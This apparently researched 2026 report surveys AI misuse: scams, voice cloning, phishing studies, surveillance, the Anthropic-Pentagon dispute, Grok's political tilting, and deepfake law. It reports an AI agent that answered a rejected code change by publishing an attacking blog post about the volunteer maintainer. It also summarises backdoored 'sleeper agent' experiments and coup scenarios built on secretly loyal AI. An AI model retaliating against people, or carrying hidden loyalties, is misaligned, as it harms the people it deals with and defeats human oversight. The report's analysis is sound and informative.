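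A related group targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers who could recover the losses for a fee, using fake New York State Bar Association membership cards made with AI. They also had a website imitating the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims report fraud. They asked ChatGPT most often for translation.

Anthropic found the largest operation of this kind. A Chinese company had built more than 20 dating apps, on which about three in four profiles were AI personas posing as real people. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. Writing that many by hand would take around 175 people, each sending two messages a minute for eight hours every day. The users paid for in-app coins to keep chatting. When a user became suspicious, a hired human could appear on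 a live video call, which Claude could not do. Anthropic gives no figure for the users' losses.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning is most useful to a fraudster when the victim already trusts the person being imitated. In early 2025, someone using what appeared to be the cloned voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, called several of the country's richest businesspeople and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly a million euros, which the police later traced and froze.

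A year earlier, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong had received an email, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video call on which everyone else, including the finance chief and several colleagues, was a deepfake. He made transfers worth about $25 million. The email had relied on secrecy, urgency and false authority, which are standard in business fraud, but it took the deepfakes to overcome his doubts.

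Much less is known about ordinary cases, such as a call from a crying "grandson" who says he has been arrested. Callers tricked grandparents this way before voice cloning existed, relying on a bad line and the grandparent's panic. Few victims record the call, so they and the police usually can't tell whether the voice was cloned.

### Does AI write better phishing emails?

A phishing email is designed to get someone to click a harmful link or give up a password. Spear phishing emails are written for one particular person. Researchers can test spear phishing by sending people harmless links and counting the clicks.

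In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people. An AI system searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent a tailored email. Of the people who received one, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails that a person had improved and 12% for generic spam sent to a control group.

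The gap between 12% and 54% shows that tailoring helps, whether AI or human experts do it. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between AI and the experts could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. In an earlier and larger test, IBM sent phishing emails to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. 14% clicked on a human-written email and 11% clicked on one by ChatGPT, but the human team spent 16 hours on theirs, while the ChatGPT version took five minutes.

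Click rates also depend heavily on who receives the emails. In 2025 Reuters and Heiding sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older American volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The test had no human-written emails for comparison. A click is only the first step, and many people who follow a link will stop when a page asks for their bank details.

These tests give little reason to think that AI writes more convincing phishing emails than a skilled person. But tailoring an email by hand takes hours, so it was worth doing only for valuable targets. If AI can do it for a few cents, a retired teacher with modest savings becomes worth a tailored email too.

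### How much fraud is due to AI?

Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI's complaint centre for 2025, up from $16.6 billion for 2024. About 22,000 of roughly a million complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of the total.

The true share could be higher or lower. A man who falls in love with a chatbot on a dating app may never learn that he wasn't talking to a woman, so his complaint won't mention AI. But even when a complaint does mention AI, the scam might have worked without it. Some victims may also blame a deepfake because that is less embarrassing than admitting they believed a stranger.

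The trend in reported losses doesn't show how much AI has contributed either. Losses roughly tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. They doubled in the next three years. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but cryptocurrency, which makes payments hard to reverse, and the growth of scam centres in South-East Asia are at least as good an explanation.

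### An AI agent attacks a volunteer

In all of these cases, a person chose to harm someone, but in a February 2026 case, a person may not have. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts, as a volunteer. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the agent software OpenClaw, submitted a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human contributor.

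The agent responded with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The Decoder reports that the agent had researched his background and presented him as a gatekeeper who felt threatened. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. An AI tool had invented the quotations, and the site withdrew the article.

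The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to free software on its own. He apologised and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right, but none to attack anyone.

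No outsider has been able to confirm the operator's account, and he has an obvious reason to blame the software. 404 Media also notes that humans pretending to be AI produced much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had acted alone. Even if it did, the operator is responsible for giving an argumentative agent a blog and leaving it unsupervised.

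The post did limited damage, partly because Shambaugh answered it publicly and many people took his side. Someone less confident might have accepted the code to get the post removed. If a person has little else online, a false post about them could also be the first thing an employer's AI tool finds, just as false claims about James Talarico filled a gap in news coverage.

### What AI added

The cases differ widely in how much of the work AI did:

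| Case | What AI added | What people did by older means |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Translation, profiling, some posts and fake evidence | Ran accounts, filed complaints, forged papers, pressured families |
| Grok images | The images, within seconds, and their publication | Chose the victims and typed the requests |
| Dating apps | Most of the profiles and conversations | Made video calls, built the business and collected payments |
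| Arup and Crosetto | Familiar faces and voices | Invented the emergency and supplied the bank accounts |
| Phishing tests | Research and writing in minutes | Designed the scheme |
| Shambaugh | Research, writing, publication and perhaps the decision to attack | Set up the agent and left it running |

Without AI, the Chinese police would have worked somewhat more slowly and with weaker language skills, but they could still have threatened a dissident's parents. The Cambodian scammers would have needed more translators. But the flood of images on X depended almost entirely on AI, because very few of the people who typed a request would have spent an afternoon editing a photograph. Restricting a tool often stops people who are acting on a cruel impulse, but a determined organisation will look for another one. When X restricted the feature, the number of images fell sharply. Axios' *Governments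 are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that when Anthropic cut off state users who had been spying on people with Claude, it saw some of them move to open-source models.

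## What could a government or an AI company do with systems it controls?

Governments and AI companies have lawful access to the systems they control, so they don't need fake accounts to use them. They often hold data that an outsider would have to steal, such as visa applications or records of what users have typed. They also have power over the people who might stop them, since a government appoints officials and awards contracts, and an owner can dismiss engineers. Some of what they could do is legal, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent it.

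### From records to judgments

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and it also used informants. Computers later made records easier to store and search, but people still had to read them.

LLMs can do much of the reading needed to monitor people. Software first links the records that seem to belong to one person, such as a visa application, a social media account and a news report about a protest. A model then summarises the person's posts and compares them with a criterion an official has written in ordinary language, for example "supports a terrorist organisation". An officer sees a ranked list of names with a short explanation beside each. Older software could find every post containing the word "Hamas", but it was bad at telling supporters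 from critics and journalists.

More than 55 million people hold US visas. If reviewing each person took an analyst an hour, reviewing them all would take about 30,000 analysts working for a year. An AI agent cost $1 to $4 per person in the experiment on identifying forum users. At that rate, reviewing every visa holder would cost $55 million to $220 million, which a large government can easily afford.

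The model would make a huge number of errors. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 visa holders supports a terrorist organisation, and that the model correctly classifies 99% of supporters and 99% of everyone else. It would flag about 5,400 supporters and 550,000 other people, so about 99 of every 100 people flagged would not be supporters. Officers could check each case, but they would have more than half a million files to read and little reason to look beyond a confident summary.

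Better accuracy would help only if the system selected people on legitimate grounds. A system that found every critic of the government without a mistake would be worse than one that missed half of them.

### Visa holders in the United States

In March 2025 the US government launched the "Catch and Revoke" programme. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, summarising a report by Axios, describes a plan to have AI review student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas after its attack on Israel in October 2023. Officials also planned to search a student database, news reports and lawsuits for arrests at protests. *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis, reported about 300 revoked visas. That August the State Department said it was reviewing all 55 million visa holders for possible deportation violations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge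 rules State Department can’t deny visas using Trump travel ban* (2025).

The government calls the programme a national security measure and argues that a visa is a privilege. Kristi Noem, as Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote that people who advocate violence and terrorism should lose that privilege.

The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by three labour unions (the UAW, CWA and AFT), alleges that officials are punishing lawful opinions, including support for Palestinians, criticism of Israel and remarks about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It describes union members who have deleted accounts, given up union positions or stopped going to protests. It also quotes a document in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) justified buying software from the company Penlink by saying it could extract intelligence in ways that "would not be feasible through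 manual searches alone". A federal judge allowed the case to continue on 1 October 2026, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026), but has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

How much of the work AI does is uncertain. Some of the best-documented targeting relied on human analysts and a private website's list. In an earlier trial, an ICE official testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, many of them from Canary Mission, a site that lists people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. The judge in that case ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian views. But even surveillance that works poorly can silence people, because a student who believes that software reads every post may stop posting.

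### Police software in Xinjiang

China's government has gone much further in Xinjiang, a region where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live. In *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) examined the code of an app that connects police there to a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system combines records from checkpoints, phones, cars and homes, and flags people for officers to investigate. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, and having any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp, on a phone.

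According to a leaked police bulletin published by journalists, more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang were recorded as "suspicious" in one week of June 2017, and police sent about 15,700 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism and extremism after a series of deadly attacks, and has called the leaked documents fabricated.

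Police did all this before LLMs were in wide use, and the rules Human Rights Watch found were often simple, such as flagging a car whose driver wasn't its registered owner. Mass repression therefore doesn't require advanced AI. An LLM could also judge what people write and say, which simple rules do badly. The more important difference between the two countries is that visa holders' unions could take the American government to court. Laws can also ban some systems in advance, as the EU's limits on social scoring and biometric surveillance do.

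### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict the US government's use of its AI for surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

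The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American police have generally needed a warrant since 2018 to get a person's phone location history from the phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. A few purchased records reveal little, but an agency could use a model to combine millions of them into files on almost everyone, possibly without breaking any law.

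The department held that the law should set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call for permission whenever it needed an exception. He had a point, because a commander can't wait for a company's permission during an attack, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive.

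On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

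Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled differently. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law Hegseth had used concerns sabotage by adversaries, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a contract that "we are very close here". The court also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

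The ruling did not end the exclusion, because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law. In September, Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

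On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

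Anthropic could not have enforced its two restrictions technically even if it had kept them. It can't see what the department types into Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department has it. A worried official could cite a contract, and a court might be able to enforce it, but someone inside the department would first have to report the breach.

### Tilting a chatbot

An AI company can affect politics more directly by changing what its chatbot tells the public. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the software adds to every conversation and that users usually can't see. Post-training takes longer, but it lets the company reward answers that favour one side until the model gives them without being instructed to. The company can also choose which websites the chatbot searches and which subjects it avoids.

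In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *The New York Times* measured such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*).

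By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to the *Times* findings quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Elon Musk could evidently move Grok's answers but not control them precisely. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok back towards neutral.

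Musk would describe this as correcting a bias, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke". Studies often find that chatbots lean slightly left. People don't agree on what a neutral answer is, so outsiders can detect a change more easily than prove a bias. Outsiders could test the changes to Grok partly because xAI had started publishing its system prompts in May 2025, after blaming an unauthorised edit for replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Changes made through training would be much harder to trace.

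A chatbot may also favour its owner when nobody has told it to. Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said the model took "What do you think?" to mean it should agree with xAI or Musk. The company added an instruction to give independent answers.

### Do tilted answers change users' views?

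*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot that secretly leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could discuss the budget with the chatbot. On average, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

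The chatbots also changed opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. People probably had weak views on these subjects, so the effect might be smaller for abortion or immigration. Most participants asked simple questions, such as what the term meant, and few asked for the chatbot's opinion. A biased chatbot can therefore influence people who only want information.

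Instructing a model to take a political side seems to influence users much more than the model's default bias does. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had voters discuss policy issues with different models. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted voters' views by more than 10 points compared with models given no such instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, even though many gave strongly partisan answers on particular topics when the researchers tested them separately.

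Grok's July 2025 instructions fall somewhere between these two conditions. They changed its answers but didn't make persuasion a goal, and the *Times* test did not measure users' opinions. Even a weak effect could matter, because a chatbot's owner, unlike a campaign, doesn't have to find people willing to talk. If two million voters asked one chatbot about an election and its bias changed 1 in 100 of their votes, that would be 20,000 votes.

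Warnings might reduce the effect, as they did in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison. One of their warnings showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party the participant opposed. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced as much as people who didn't, but those two groups may have differed in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so their result is better evidence that a warning in advance helps. A warning can help only if someone outside the company discovers the tilt.

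### Could AI replace the people a ruler needs?

No ruler can arrest protesters, read letters and run ministries alone. Soldiers, police and officials have to cooperate, and they can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems could do this work and obeyed one person, a small group could seize power, or a leader could stay in office illegally, without persuading many people to help.

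They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A company's leaders could build secret loyalties into systems they sell to the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design to overpower everyone else. The podcast AXRP (2025) began its interview with Davidson by discussing how people stage coups without AI, and his argument is strongest on this history.

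In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems built to obey Yoon might have carried out the same orders in full.

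The evidence that AI could replace such people is much weaker. AI can already do part of the reading, translating and reporting that a secret police force needs, as it did for the Chinese police who harassed dissidents abroad. But nobody has shown that it could occupy a parliament or guard thousands of prisoners, and armed drones still need people to maintain and supply them. Davidson and his co-authors write about future systems that are more capable than people at most tasks. A ruler might not need to replace everyone, though. If surveillance identified the officers most likely to refuse an order, he could dismiss them beforehand.

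Laboratory experiments offer some evidence that AI systems could be given secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams discovered a hidden aim that other researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed did not have access to the model's internal workings or training data, and a company that wanted to hide a loyalty could deny outsiders that access too. These experiments show that people can build hidden behaviour into a model, but not that an army of machines could pass every inspection and then change sides.

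Exclusive access is plausible for short periods. Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. But the best open-weight models have recently been only three or four months behind the best closed ones, and several companies compete at the top, so opponents of a coup would probably have strong AI as well. Davidson and his co-authors reply that AI could speed up AI research, allowing the leading company to pull far ahead. Nobody knows whether such a lead would last long enough for a coup.

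Governments can quickly drop restrictions on how they use AI. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI. Sceptics can argue that armies adopt new technology slowly and that legislatures would notice machines replacing soldiers, which is reassuring about the risk of a sudden switch from soldiers to machines.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A model that refuses illegal orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. But someone has to decide which orders are illegal, and if the AI company decides, Hegseth's complaint about an unelected veto has some merit. A legislature could address that complaint by writing the limits into law for every supplier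 and letting courts settle disputes. That would work less well against a leader who already controls the legislature and ignores the courts.

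## What do laws forbid and require?

A legislature that wants to stop sexual deepfakes could ban the apps that make them, order websites to remove them, or punish the people who post them. It has similar choices with election fakes and campaign chatbots. The European Union mostly regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. The United States has no federal law like the EU's, and most American rules cover particular kinds of content or what users do.

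### Banned AI systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets fines for violating those bans of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The dating apps full of AI personas would probably meet these conditions if they operated in the EU, since users paid to keep talking to people who didn't exist. A chatbot that tricks someone into voting for another party is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the changed vote was at least reasonably likely to cause significant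 harm.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could apply to a chatbot that poses as a lawyer and targets pensioners who have lost their savings to fraud.

The Act also bans social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city could not refuse someone a flat because software gave their social media posts a low score.

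Several bans concern biometric data, such as faces and voices. Companies may not build face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's politics or religion. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. These bans don't cover a system that guesses someone's party from their forum posts, because text isn't biometric data, but EU data protection law restricts such a system by treating political opinions as sensitive data.

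The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon if that dispute had arisen in Europe.

### Disclosure duties and a delay

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. AI-made content also needs machine-readable marks that help software detect it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

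The company that supplies a chatbot or image generator must build in the notice and the marks. Whoever uses the system to make a deepfake must label it, unless they make deepfakes purely as a hobby. Works that are obviously satirical or artistic need only a discreet label that doesn't spoil them. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a code of practice on marking is voluntary.

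The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence an election or how people vote. Suppliers of these systems will have to assess risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Tools that voters never encounter, such as software that plans canvassers' routes, are exempt. A general-purpose chatbot would probably also fall outside this category, even if its owner slanted its political answers, because the owner could argue that the chatbot was not intended to influence votes.

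The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and the EU published it only nine days before the deadline, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) points out. A chatbot built to win votes in France's presidential election in spring 2027 will therefore have to identify itself as AI but won't have to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

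| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring and some biometric uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators that were on the market before August |
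| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including those for systems meant to influence votes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

### Nudification tools

The ban that began on 2 December 2026 covers apps that advertise themselves as undressing people. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against making such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban can therefore apply to general-purpose chatbots such as Grok, which users turned into a mass producer of sexualised images. Grok's owner could truthfully say that it was not built for that purpose, but would still have to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

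The word "reasonable" is open to interpretation, especially for open-weight models. Regulators will have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if users can easily remove it.

Minnesota passed its own ban on AI nudification in May 2026, with only one legislator voting against it. xAI, which makes Grok, sued five days before the ban was due to start on 1 August. A federal court has twice refused to block the ban (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). In the second ruling, the judge reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. That reasoning has little bearing on whether the ban is constitutional. Masnick argues that the ban is far too broad, although he thinks people who use such tools deserve to be shunned (*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*,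 2026).

### Political advertising in the EU

A separate EU regulation has applied to political advertising since October 2025, whether or not the ads use AI. Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political and names who paid for it, with further details such as the cost and any targeting. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people supplied and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads in the three months before an election.

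In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU. Google objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal ended a lot of targeted advertising, but it also took away a cheap way for new parties to reach voters. It didn't affect covert operations that post through fake accounts, because they don't need to buy ads.

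### Intimate images in the United States

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which explains the procedure in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

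Unlike the EU's ban, the Act doesn't forbid making an image of an adult or supplying the tool that makes it. A woman shown undressed in a Grok-generated picture on X could have had it removed only after finding it, and her colleagues could have seen it by then. She would have had to repeat the process for each new version.

Civil liberties groups worry instead that a platform with 48 hours to decide may remove lawful pictures to be safe. The Act doesn't guarantee the person who posted them a way to appeal. Before the Act passed, President Trump told Congress that he would use it for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The Act covers only intimate images, so a request to remove an ordinary political cartoon would be invalid, but a cautious platform might comply anyway.

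State laws fill some of the gaps. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* counts 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes by January 2026.

### AI voices in phone calls

After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. A campaign therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with a cloned voice, even if the candidate agreed to have their voice cloned. The ruling applies whether or not the message is true, but it doesn't cover text messages written by a chatbot.

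### Election deepfakes in the states

No federal law governs the use of AI in elections, as Bode and Groome note, but some older laws still apply. For example, a candidate's campaign may not fraudulently pose as a rival's campaign. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission confirmed that this ban applies whatever technology the campaign uses, but it decided not to write new rules for AI.

States have done much more. Texas passed the earliest law in Public Citizen's *Tracker*, in June 2019, and 31 states had such a law by July 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most allow a deceptive fake if it carries a disclaimer, but Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban it even with one. Many apply only in the period shortly before an election, usually the last 90 days. Minnesota's penalties are unusually severe, since a state or local candidate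 who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

Whether a political deepfake is illegal can depend on when it is published and whom it depicts, because state laws are worded differently. Texas makes it a crime to create a deepfake video intended to injure a candidate and publish it within 30 days of an election, with up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024). The video falsely accusing James Talarico appeared two weeks before the vote, so it probably broke this law. The Republicans' Senate committee released its deepfake of him in March, months too early for the law to apply. In Montana the false accusation would probably have been legal, because the state's law covers fakes that depict a candidate or party, and the video showed a supposed former pupil.

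### The free speech objection

The First Amendment protects most false statements about politics, because a government that can punish political lies can also punish its critics by calling them liars. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but both usually require proof of actual harm. When a law restricts speech because of its subject, American courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show that it has a compelling goal and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

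California's law AB 2839 failed this test. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling goal, and cited the fake Biden call. But the law allowed anyone who received a deceptive fake to sue if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, even if it fooled nobody. The law also treated fakes that hurt a candidate differently from fakes that helped one, which made it biased against criticism.

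Mendez also found the law too vague, since nobody can reliably predict what will hurt a candidate. A fake clip of a politician calling for open borders, for example, might please some voters and anger others. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Kamala Harris parody that had prompted the lawsuit. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke", and at the required size it could fill the whole screen.

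Earlier that month Mendez had struck down a second California law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). He relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. Courts may therefore strike down state laws that require platforms to remove election deepfakes, even if those laws don't violate free speech protections.

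In January 2026, a court struck down a Hawaii law that made it illegal to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate. The law applied from February to November of every election year. The court held that the state could have relied on corrections, voter education and existing laws instead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

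Montana's law required only a disclaimer, but it applied to fakes meant to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters. In September a judge found that it probably violated the First Amendment. Her order protects only the former legislator and the political committee who sued, according to *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Mendez's order on AB 2839 likewise covers only the named plaintiffs. Officials could still try to enforce these laws against other people, though they would probably lose.

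Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes is still in force for procedural reasons. A state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it after sharing the Harris parody without a label. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to block the law because she had waited 16 months to ask, and noted that she had voted for it. The court said its role was not to give guidance on questions it did not need to decide (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*). In a separate case, a judge rejected X's early attempt to block the law, finding that the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld (2025), *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

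Supporters of these laws reply that a deepfake is worse than an ordinary lie because it is forged evidence, and that it spreads too quickly for corrections to catch up. The Hawaii plaintiffs' expert answered that written falsehoods also spread quickly and stick in people's minds. Storm-1516 supports his point, since it reached millions in 2024 without using AI.

Later events, however, have weakened the courts' confidence in the alternatives. In California, the plaintiffs' expert cited Grok as an example of effective large-scale fact-checking, but Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the false accusation against Talarico. The Hawaii court relied heavily on teaching voters to spot fakes, whereas Ternovski and colleagues found that general warnings mainly made people doubt real videos.

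Another reply is that requiring a disclaimer doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Janet Ellis, who sponsored the Montana law, made this argument in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* also predicted that narrow disclosure rules would do better in court than bans. But the Montana ruling shows that a disclosure rule can still fail, perhaps especially when it singles out attacks. Another California law, AB 2355, requires political committees to label AI-generated ads (WashU Law's *Political Media*). Such a rule seems easier to defend if it treats praise and criticism alike and exempts comedians.

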